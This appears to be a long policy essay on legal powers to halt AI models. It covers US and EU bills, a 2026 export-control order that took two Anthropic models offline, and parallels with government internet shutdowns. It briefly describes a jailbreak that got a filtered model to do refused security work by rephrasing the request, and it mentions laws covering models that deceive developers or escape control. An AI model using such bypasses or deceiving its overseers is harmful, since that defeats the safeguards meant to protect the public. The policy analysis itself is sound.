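| AI Incident Reporting Act | Serious incidents, some near misses and categories added by rule | The developer reports to the Commerce Department | No | Introduced in the House |
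| US drug law | An imminent hazard to public health | Immediate suspension of approval | No | In force |
| US pesticide law | An imminent hazard, and an emergency if there is no time for a hearing | Immediate suspension of the product | No | In force |

Article 93 has the most open-ended trigger of the AI laws in the table. The Commission may request measures to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The separate power to request that a model be restricted, withdrawn or recalled requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web notes that nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has used the power, because its AI Office publishes nothing about it.

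The EU law may also not cover the Hugging Face intrusion. The Commission can recall a model from the market, but OpenAI had never put the main research model on sale. According to The Next Web, even the duty to report the incident is unsettled for that reason.

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is death or injury resulting from stolen or altered model weights, and the second is death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The fourth requires no harm and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

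SB 53 handles deception better than the AI Kill Switch Act does. It counts deception only when it involves greater catastrophic risk, which rules out the case of the deleted file. It also exempts only deception in evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". A hacking test is not obviously designed to make agents deceive their own developer, so deception during one could still count. SB 53 also shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

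Congress may limit such state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on frontier AI oversight, would stop states from adding new duties on incident reporting and some other subjects. Broadband Breakfast reports that a summary published in November instead describes keeping state laws that give more protection.

The other proposals include two more US shutdown bills, S. 5417 in the Senate and one from Representative Kean in the House, and a British amendment of May 2026 on data centres. Legal authority over data centres could in principle reach the adapted agent in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, which an order to the developer would not. But Colgan and colleagues warn that backup generators can keep a site running after officials cut its grid connection, and that current US proposals focus on who may order a halt and neglect how to carry it out.

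### Precise numbers or open-ended wording

With a numerical trigger, companies and courts know in advance what can justify a shutdown. Officials cannot easily invent ten deaths to punish a critic, or explain them away when they are reluctant to act. Numbers can also shorten arguments during an emergency. According to Colgan and colleagues, a shutdown can fail because people don't agree quickly enough that a system has escaped control.

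The AI Kill Switch Act's numerical thresholds are weak because they measure completed harm. Ten people must die before that part of the trigger applies, and economists may need weeks to estimate whether damage has passed $100 million. A company would have a strong incentive to argue that the damage was below that amount. The thresholds are also hard to defend as a test of whether a halt is worthwhile, since past damage is often a poor guide to how much more a halt would prevent.

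Open-ended wording suits dangers that legislators did not foresee, and few would have listed an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The phenformin and 2,4,5-T cases also suggest that officials can use a broad emergency power sparingly. The EPA's emergency suspension of the weedkiller DCPA in 2024 was its first in almost forty years. Rare use is only moderately reassuring. It may mean that officials were too cautious about using the power, and a drug regulator has less to gain politically from a suspension than a government may have from silencing a popular source of information.

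That possibility lies behind the dispute over California's plans, which grew in 2026 with an executive order in September and recommendations in November. Critics call the plans a censorship risk. Models write about elections, religion and public officials, so a power to halt them is also a power over speech. The AI Kill Switch Act raises the same problem on a smaller scale. It requires companies to be able to suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking a model's terms of service, which often restrict lawful speech. An order would still require a covered incident and a proportionate response, but the definition of an incident is loose enough that these requirements offer only modest protection.

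Defenders of an emergency power can fairly argue that stopping a model from breaking into hospital computer systems has nothing to do with the model's opinions. This is convincing if the trigger is physical harm, intrusion or escape from control, but much less convincing if an official may order a halt whenever it seems appropriate. Even a narrow trigger offers little protection against abuse if nobody outside the government can examine the evidence.

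The AI Incident Reporting Act takes an intermediate approach by letting an official add new categories through rulemaking. That process normally gives the public notice and a chance to object, so an official could not create a category on the day of a dispute to use against one company. But it is too slow for a sudden danger that nobody anticipated.

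## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The US government had no AI shutdown law in June 2026, so it used export-control rules to halt two of Anthropic's models. The restrictions lasted 18 days, and people still disagree about whether they were a justified halt, an honest false alarm or a pretext.

### An earlier quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in court when the order came. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later his department ordered Claude's removal from military systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude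 Supply Label* (2026). The label also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that no US business had received the label before.

Hegseth had acted under two different laws, and Anthropic's lawsuits over them had opposite results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. Lin wrote that the government's actions "were based on a desire to make a ...", as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one and rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of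 Anthropic* (2026). The majority took seriously Hegseth's worry that an over-restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Both cases concerned the Pentagon's conduct, so they are only indirect evidence about the Commerce Department's motives in June.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. As a safety margin, it set them to block many harmless requests too.

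Researchers immediately looked for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. On launch day Xander Davies, who leads this kind of testing at Britain's AI Security Institute, announced that his team had built one within hours. The team had also made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

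Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found another bypass. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any "foreign person", in any country, could access either model. People living in the United States counted as foreign unless they were citizens or lawful permanent residents, and Anthropic's employees were not exempt. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

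Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique over 99 percent of the time, but that it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

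The withdrawal came with conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic agreed to work with government officials on protocols for these and future models, and to tell them about malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to demand a licence again if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised officials early access to new models and their safeguards, and staff and computing power for government testing.

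### A private letter with immediate effect

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, a tool of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau usually controls an item by publishing a rule, but it can use an "is informed" notice to tell one company privately that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation, and the government doesn't have to publish the letter or its evidence. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such notices fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly.

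Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law didn't require it, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences. A company could therefore need approval from several departments to sell a model abroad, while one department could stop the sales on its own.

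Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the letter poorly fits the rules it cites. One rule covers military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but Lutnick applied the restriction to all foreigners and did not identify the military use he feared. He also relied on a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology.

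It is also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights probably receives the technology, but a customer gets answers from a server without seeing the weights. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

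Commerce could answer that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on large numbers of its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic itself has warned about this. But Harvard Law Review points out that programmers can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed-export rule still exempts finished programs.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers another theory, that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they help people build cyberattack tools. This could justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would require showing that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block them. Rozenshtein finds the legal framework plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher quoted by Herrera and Nolan, calls the order's legal basis "very shaky". In January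 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law already covered it.

On 10 June, two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. This was a very different power from the one used in the order, and he also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He could therefore object to the order without opposing every government decision to halt a model.

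### Two accounts of the same Friday

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that the administration acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes that there was any serious flaw.

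| Question | Government side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It could make a cyber weapon work, according to Sacks | It was narrow and exposed a few minor, known flaws |
| Could other models do the same? | An official said no other model reached the level of Mythos | Older, rival and weaker models could |
| Did officials give Anthropic a chance to act? | They asked for hours, and it refused | It had 90 minutes and received no technical details |
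| Why did the order follow? | It was a last resort | It was a misunderstanding |

The Amazon report remains the main evidence. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read it at Anthropic's request, describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took code with known or planted flaws and asked three Claude models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and turned the results, in several manual steps, into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work.

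Her description makes the bypass sound slightly more innocent than Anthropic's later account does. By 30 June the company had acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it reported that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also claims that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Both claims come from a company with a great deal at stake, but if the second is true, the department's technical staff thought more highly of the original safeguards than the order implied.

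If Anthropic's comparison is right, halting Fable 5 prevented almost none of the harm this technique could do, because an attacker could use another model. The risk from the next jailbreak is a better argument for the government's order. Anthropic had described the hacking skills of Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from accessing those skills.

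However, a minor bypass is weak evidence that those safeguards were about to fail. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find minor bypasses, so one was likely to turn up whether or not the stronger protections were sound. The British team's progress towards a universal jailbreak was more worrying, though Anthropic reported on 30 June that nobody had yet completed one.

### Pretext or good faith

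People suspect the order was a pretext partly because of what officials have said. Fortune (2026) reports that two days after the order, Hegseth boasted that his department had "kicked Anthropic out of our building" and that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". The previous October, Sacks had accused the company of using fear to shape regulation in its own favour. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some controls on frontier models, asking whether security was the real motive. It also notes that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which has similar abilities to find and repair software flaws.

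The claim that officials singled out Anthropic weakened on 26 June, when OpenAI announced it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The government still treated the companies unequally, since OpenAI received a request about an unreleased model and Anthropic received a compulsory order about one already on sale.

Some evidence also suggests that officials acted in good faith. They had a specific technical report from a company that would lose money if Anthropic did badly, and other companies had called too. They met Anthropic's staff within days, and Sacks said publicly that he wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic fixed the problem. The early lifting of the order is weaker evidence of good faith, because officials could have lifted it either because they sincerely feared the model and it had been repaired, or because they wanted leverage and had won concessions.

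A third explanation is that officials had a real security concern beyond the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

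Concern about foreign access explains the order's scope better than the jailbreak does, because a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is no obvious reason to withdraw Mythos 5 from vetted partners. Mythos 5 also returned first to organisations in the United States, which is consistent with that concern. If foreign access was the main motive, the jailbreak gave officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted.

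The public evidence suggests that officials were sincerely worried and didn't invent the concern, but it doesn't show that the bypass justified a worldwide halt. The hostility between the two sides may have made officials quicker to disbelieve Amodei's assurances. They could have acted in good faith and still required less evidence than they would have for a company they trusted.

Much of the dispute could be settled with documents that the government and the companies already have. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which four House members from both parties signed, asked for many of them on 18 June. The most useful would be:

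- the full Amazon report and the warnings from the other companies
- any government tests of Fable 5 before the order, with results for rival models on the same tasks
- call records and messages from 11 and 12 June, showing what officials told Anthropic and what they asked it to do
- drafts of export controls from before the launch, with the reasons officials gave for them

Tests showing that only Fable 5 gave attackers dangerous new help would strongly support the order. Messages about punishing Anthropic would point to the stated reason being a pretext, even if the tests had also worried someone. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments, but he did not say what its assessment in this case had found.

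### Effects on customers, defenders, allies and rivals

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working, so the order disrupted customers much less than halting everything the company runs would have. Some customers still objected strongly. Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June to have the order cancelled, The Next Web (2026) reports.

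Cyber defenders lost a tool that many considered valuable. Dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, although Moussouris says they had not read Amazon's report. They wrote within days of the order, too early to count the software flaws left unrepaired because of it. The new classifier may do more lasting harm, since it makes Fable 5 refuse more of the routine work that defenders need.

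The order also applied to allied governments and companies. US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but foreign members of Glasswing did not. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with officials to restore their access. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a presidential memorandum a week earlier had required US security agencies to make sure no supplier could disable AI that American forces depend on.

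A ban on foreign nationals could exclude researchers whom an AI company needs to fix a flaw. Graylin and Rosenwasser write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading US laboratories are foreign-born. The order would have excluded a smaller share, because many foreign-born employees are citizens or permanent residents.

Competitors quickly used the order in their marketing. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as available across borders. Japan's Sakana offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser treat these launches as responses to Washington. The order plausibly prompted the slogans and perhaps the timing, but developers need far longer than a day to build a model. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the growth of Chinese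 open-weight models to about 61 percent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. Much of that growth came before June, so it is better evidence that customers had alternatives to American models than that the order drove them away.

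## How internet shutdown powers came to be used for censorship

Governments have halted very few AI models, but many have been cutting off the internet for years. An internet shutdown can be a complete blackout, a deliberate slowdown or a block on a service such as WhatsApp. The legal powers behind shutdowns resemble those proposed for AI, since in both cases an official declares an emergency and tells a few companies to switch something off.

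### What the yearly counts include

The digital rights organisation Access Now and its #KeepItOn coalition recorded at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, according to *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026). That is the highest total so far, up from 304 in 2024. Myanmar had 95, India 65 and Pakistan 20. There is no full count for 2026 yet, but 75 of the 2025 shutdowns continued into this year. *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that indefinite shutdowns are increasing every year.

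| What was happening | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries | Typical official reason, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 | Drone attacks, enemy hacking |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 | National security, public safety |
| Elections | 12 | 8 | Precaution against unrest |
| School exams | 11 | 6 | Preventing cheating |

Six of the election shutdowns also count as protest shutdowns. Others coincided with religious holidays or official visits. Authorities often give no reason, and outside India they acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns. *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (Schneier, 2025) lists five large shutdowns that autumn and notes that officials explained or acknowledged only one.

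Shutdown totals depend heavily on the counting rules. Access Now's *KeepItOn data methodology* includes only disruptions that last more than an hour and that researchers can attribute to a deliberate act. It counts each decision once, so Iraq's six exam shutdowns in 2025 include 52 separate disruptions, and a block that lasts all year counts as one shutdown. The Internet Society's separate tracker counted 59 exam shutdowns in 2025, while Access Now counted 11. Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* reports that 71 percent of the 916 events in the Internet Society's tracker lasted a day or less, but that the blocks still in force on particular services or content have a median duration of more than 900 days.

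Both trackers miss many events. Access Now's partners report hundreds or thousands of disruptions across Russia since May 2025, but its dataset so far includes only 17 that Russian authorities imposed inside the country. China has few recorded shutdowns because its permanent filtering makes them less necessary. India's total is high partly because its courts require officials to publish shutdown orders.

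The 313 shutdowns also include some caused by hackers or by air strikes on power stations, which involve no legal power. The total is therefore a poor measure of how often officials abuse emergency powers, and individual cases are more informative.

### How an emergency order becomes routine

Egypt's shutdown in January 2011 was an early example. A 2003 law let the authorities take control of telecommunications services in a natural disaster, a general mobilisation or any other case concerning national security. Late on 27 January, with mass protests planned for the next day, officials told the main internet providers to disconnect. Most of the country went offline within the hour and stayed offline for five days. Vodafone, one of the operators, said Egyptian law obliged it to comply. In May a court fined the deposed president, Hosni Mubarak, and two former officials about $90 million over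 the shutdown, but a higher court cancelled the fine in 2018.

Later shutdowns have often followed a similar sequence:

1. A law sets a broad trigger, such as "public safety", and leaves officials to decide what it covers.
2. An official issues an order without asking a court, because an emergency might not wait.
3. The order goes privately to the companies, and the public finds out when phones stop working.
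4. The companies obey, because there are only a few of them and they need government licences to operate.
5. The official renews the order, or never gave it an end date.
6. A court reviews the order months or years later, when the protest or election is over.

There is a reasonable argument for most of these steps individually. A court may be too slow in a real emergency, and publishing an order in advance could help the people it is meant to stop. But together, the steps allow an official to silence a population for as long as it suits the official, with little risk of punishment.

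Governments can also expand their reasons for using such a power. Papua New Guinea's police minister blocked Facebook for two days in March 2025 under a national security law that the government had said was for fighting terrorism and cybercrime. The stated reasons for the block were misinformation and pornography, and it coincided with a scheduled court appearance by the prime minister in a corruption case. Venezuela's government announced a ten-day block on the social network X in August 2024, after a disputed election, and was still blocking it in 2025. Tanzania went from one shutdown in 2020 to eight in 2025, including a five-day national blackout during an election in which security forces killed protesters.

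*Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026) describes shutdowns as once rare and now a routine response to political tension. One likely reason is that the official who orders a shutdown suffers almost none of the harm it causes. In the threshold formula, such an official treats H as close to zero, so almost any risk of unrest seems to justify a shutdown. The official may also expect to be blamed for a riot, but not for a shutdown that turns out to have been unnecessary.

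Governments may also learn to use shutdowns from their neighbours. Mitchell reports that countries without a previous shutdown had a 9.5 percent chance of ordering their first when a bordering country had one in force the year before, compared with about 1 percent otherwise. Neighbouring countries often share wars and political crises, so this doesn't prove imitation.

### India's rules and the Kashmir shutdown

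India is a good test of whether rules can restrain shutdown powers, because it has written procedures and its Supreme Court has ruled on them. Local magistrates originally ordered shutdowns under section 144 of the criminal procedure code, a general provision for urgent cases of nuisance or danger, according to *Assessing Legality of Internet Shutdown Orders in India* by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in.

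In 2017 the central government issued rules specifically for shutdowns. A shutdown now normally needed an order from the home secretary of the central government or a state, on grounds of "public emergency" or "public safety". A committee had to review each order within five working days. The rules did not define either ground, set a maximum duration or require orders to be published.

On 4 August 2019 the authorities cut phone and internet services in Kashmir, hours before the central government revoked the region's autonomy. The government said it feared violence and terrorism, which had a long history there. Anuradha Bhasin, the executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, asked the Supreme Court to end the restrictions because journalists could not work. The government did not give the court all of the orders imposing the restrictions, and the judges took five months to rule.

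In *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), India's Supreme Court held that the constitution protects speech over the internet. A shutdown must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and use the least restrictive means available. Officials must publish their orders with reasons, and they may not suspend the internet indefinitely.

However, the judges told the government to review its own orders rather than restoring service themselves. Slow mobile internet returned later that month, at first only for a list of approved websites. When campaigners went back to court over the slow speeds in 2020, the judges referred the question to a committee of senior officials led by the national home secretary. 4G did not return across the region until February 2021, eighteen months after the shutdown began.

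The government added a 15-day limit in 2020 and replaced the 2017 rules in November 2024. The new rules require officials to publish each order, explain it and confine it to a defined area. Under the draft version, an order goes to a committee within 24 hours, and the committee has five days to decide whether it is lawful, according to Business Standard's *DoT's new Telecom Act rules explained*. The national committee consists of the cabinet secretary and the secretaries for legal affairs and telecommunications, so its members are all government officials, like the person who issued the order.

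SFLC.in compared orders from 2025 and early 2026 with the new rules.

| What the rules require | What SFLC.in found |
|---|---|
| A valid legal basis | Orders in Uttar Pradesh, Manipur and Assam relied on the replaced rules or the 1885 Telegraph Act; a police chief in Bihar cited no law |
| No more than 15 days | Some orders in Assam applied "until further orders" |
| The smallest area necessary | Authorities in Assam often cut off whole districts |
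| Reasons | Stock phrases about rumours and public peace |
| Publication | Most orders went only to government departments and telecoms companies |

SFLC.in's examples come from several states and involve basic requirements, though they can't give an overall rate of compliance because they aren't a random sample. Officials who ignore the rules risk little. SFLC.in's *Telecom Suspension Rules, 2024* criticises the lack of penalties and independent reviewers.

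There is even less evidence about whether the review committees work. India's parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology found that neither the telecoms department nor the home ministry kept records of the shutdowns that states ordered, so nobody can check from central records how often reviewers overturned an order. The committee also criticised the undefined grounds for shutdowns and the dominance of officials on the review bodies, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Suspension of Telecom Services/Internet and its Impact*.

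India's 65 shutdowns in 2025 were its fewest since 2017. The court ruling and the new rules may have helped, but the count would also fall if orders went unpublished. Authorities have also restricted ways to get around their controls. In December 2025, officials in Jammu and Kashmir banned unauthorised VPNs for two months, and police reportedly penalised about 800 users, some after searching their phones.

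### Togo before a regional court

Togo cut off the internet twice in September 2017 during protests against its president. Amnesty International's Togolese branch, other organisations and a journalist challenged the shutdowns in the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). The government argued that the protests could have led to civil war and that people were spreading hatred online.

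The court ruled against Togo in June 2020. It treated internet access as necessary for free expression, though not as a fundamental right in itself. National security might justify a restriction, but Togo had not pointed to any law that authorised one. The court awarded each claimant two million CFA francs, about $3,400, and ordered the government to prevent a repetition.

The ruling came nearly three years after the shutdowns and did not prevent new restrictions. When protests broke out again in June 2025, Togo blocked Facebook, Telegram, YouTube and other services. From 1 July to 5 September, it also slowed the internet so much that it was almost unusable from 9 a.m. to midnight every day. A government can also respond to a ruling based on the absence of a law by passing a very broad one.

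### Iran's 88-day blackout

Iran shut down the internet during protests in 2019, 2022 and January 2026, and during its war with Israel in June 2025. It did so again after the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and began to reconnect on 26 May, after 88 days. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) calls this the longest nationwide shutdown its annual survey has recorded.

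Iran's wartime shutdowns had a plausible security purpose. In 2025 a government spokesperson cited Israeli cyberattacks, and hackers linked to Israel attacked an Iranian bank and a cryptocurrency exchange during that war. But the government had also shut down the internet against protesters when the country was not under foreign attack. The January 2026 blackout also made it harder to document a crackdown in which a human rights group has confirmed more than 7,000 deaths.

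Some people kept their access throughout the shutdown. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that senior officials receive SIM cards that reach the global internet, while most people had only a censored national network. A government that shuts down the internet for security reasons might still exempt trusted users, but exempt officials avoid the inconvenience that might lead them to end the shutdown. Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) argues that the restoration in May did not fully reconnect Iranians to the global internet and may be the start of a hybrid system.

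### Whether shutdowns achieve their stated aims

In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), the political scientist Jan Rydzak tested the claim that shutdowns keep order by comparing daily records of protests and shutdowns across India's states and territories in 2016. Violent protest increased during shutdowns, and grew more with each successive day than it did when people stayed online. Shutdowns had no consistent effect on peaceful protest. Rydzak argues that peaceful demonstrations need more planning and communication than riots do, so a shutdown makes violence relatively easier.

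The main difficulty with the study is that officials shut down the internet when they expect violence. Comparing each state with itself over time controls for lasting differences between states, but not for officials correctly predicting that violence is about to get worse. The study is therefore better evidence that shutdowns fail to stop violence than that they cause it.

Research on Egypt also suggests that shutdowns can backfire. Navid Hassanpour found that protests spread to more parts of Cairo after the 2011 shutdown, and argued that people who lost contact with their families or the news went outside to find out what was happening. But organisers had already planned large protests for that day, so this case alone can't show how much the shutdown contributed. Nepal is a clearer example. Its government blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025 because they had not registered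 with the authorities. The block set off mass protests in which more than 75 people died. The government lifted the block four days after imposing it, and the prime minister resigned that week.

Shutdowns may serve governments' unstated purposes better than their stated ones. Anita Gohdes (2015) compared daily records of killings in Syria's civil war with nationwide internet outages and found that government forces killed significantly more people during the outages, especially in contested areas. The outages may have supported military operations by making it harder for opponents to coordinate.

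The best evidence for the governments' case comes from Germany. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz (2021) studied attacks on refugees in more than 4,000 municipalities. When hostile posts about refugees increased on Facebook, attacks rose more in places where more people used the site. This link largely disappeared during local internet or Facebook outages. Technical faults caused these outages, not government orders, so they were unlikely to coincide with expected violence. This makes the study's design stronger than Rydzak's on this point.

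Both findings could be true. A short interruption may stop a hateful post from reaching somebody ready to attack a refugee hostel, while a long one deprives a whole city of news and peaceful ways to organise. The German result supports brief, local blocks on one platform during a wave of incitement, but not an 88-day national blackout.

Drone attacks are another serious argument for shutdowns. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases far from the front with drones hidden in lorries that reportedly used Russian mobile networks. Cutting mobile data near an air base during such an attack could save aircraft and lives. But Rosson and Anthonio point out that drones don't strictly need mobile internet. They also cite a report by the news outlet The Insider on about 200 Russian shutdowns in May and June 2025, which found no drone attacks in 26 of the affected regions. Some of those shutdowns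 may have been honest precautions, but a shutdown in a region that drones never reach probably does more harm than good.

Shutdowns to prevent exam cheating have the narrowest aim and are probably the least politically motivated. Iraq has imposed them every year since 2016, typically for about two hours a day during exam periods. Mitchell notes that students can still cheat with ordinary phone calls, earpieces and Bluetooth. Even if a shutdown stopped all cheating, it would disconnect millions of people to supervise far fewer students, when schools could search those students for phones instead.

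Vodafone also concluded in a September 2026 report that shutdowns often fail to achieve their aims. As a network operator, it loses revenue whenever a government orders one.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

The legal procedures are similar enough to justify concern. The table compares internet shutdowns with the US order of June 2026 and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

| Step | Internet shutdowns | AI halts in the United States |
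|---|---|---|
| Broad trigger | "Public safety" in India | In the bill, any goal that the developer or operator did not intend |
| No prior review by a court | A home secretary decides | The Commerce Secretary decided in June; the Homeland Security Secretary would under the bill |
| Secrecy | Orders go only to telecoms companies | The June order was a private letter, which the press published four days later |
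| Few companies | Licensed network operators | A few developers of frontier models |
| No fixed end | "Until further orders" in Assam | Neither the June order nor the bill has an end date |
| Late review | Five months in the Kashmir case | A company could sue under the bill, but the order would normally stay in force meanwhile |

This resemblance doesn't show that the June order was censorship, but an official who wanted to censor a model could use the same procedure.

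People also use AI models to discuss politics, so a government that blocks Facebook before an election might have similar reasons to shut down a chatbot.

The comparison with internet shutdowns is stronger when officials fear what people will do with a model's answers than when the model itself is the source of the danger. In the first case, the model is closer to a means of communication. In the second, halting an AI agent that is breaking into computers stops the break-in, whereas shutting down a network to stop a rumour also silences everybody else.

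During a blackout, most people have no other way online, but the users of a halted model can usually switch to another, so halting a single model is a poor way to suppress information in general. It could still work as a threat, because a government could halt the model whose answers it disliked and leave more obedient competitors running. Kashmir's VPN ban suggests that if users switched to open-weight models, which no company can withdraw, officials could try to ban those too.

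AI censorship could also be harder to detect than an internet shutdown. Monitoring groups abroad can see a country's internet traffic collapse, but an AI service stays online if officials privately persuade the company to change how its model answers questions about an election. China has a low count of internet shutdowns despite its heavy censorship, and an absence of AI halts would likewise not be evidence of freedom.

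Full halts are less likely than internet shutdowns to become routine, at least while they remain expensive for powerful companies and their customers. Orders to suspend certain accounts or block certain topics cost much less, and governments could issue them at every election or protest. A law that strictly limits full halts but leaves these narrower powers vague would not prevent the more likely form of abuse. Freedom House found that some governments have already abused laws on AI-generated content to restrict expression.

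Courts may offer less protection for AI than for the internet, because they have not settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. Users could argue instead that they have a right to receive information, which the US Supreme Court has recognised in other settings.

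That argument might not defeat a national security claim. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market, even though the app had 170 million American users. TikTok went offline for about 14 hours before Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. The court accepted that the government was concerned about a foreign adversary's access to personal data, not the content of the videos. An order to halt a model for breaking into computers could rest on a similar distinction, but an official who disliked a model's political answers could also cite security and keep the evidence secret.

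## When a call to halt comes from a rival

Competitors can also misuse a halt to win customers or gain time. Suppose the head of an AI company writes to regulators that a competitor's agent is breaking into other networks, and asks them to stop it. A sincere letter would describe the danger, cite test results and stress that time is short. A company that only wanted the competitor's customers would write the same letter, because it is the most likely to work. The writer's motives may also be mixed, since people easily believe a warning that would make them money. Amazon, whose report led to the June 2026 order, was both an investor in Anthropic and a developer of competing models.

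### Why listeners discount interested speakers

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs rise. If every new model needed $20 million of safety tests, a lab with billions in revenue would barely notice, but a startup might have to give up.

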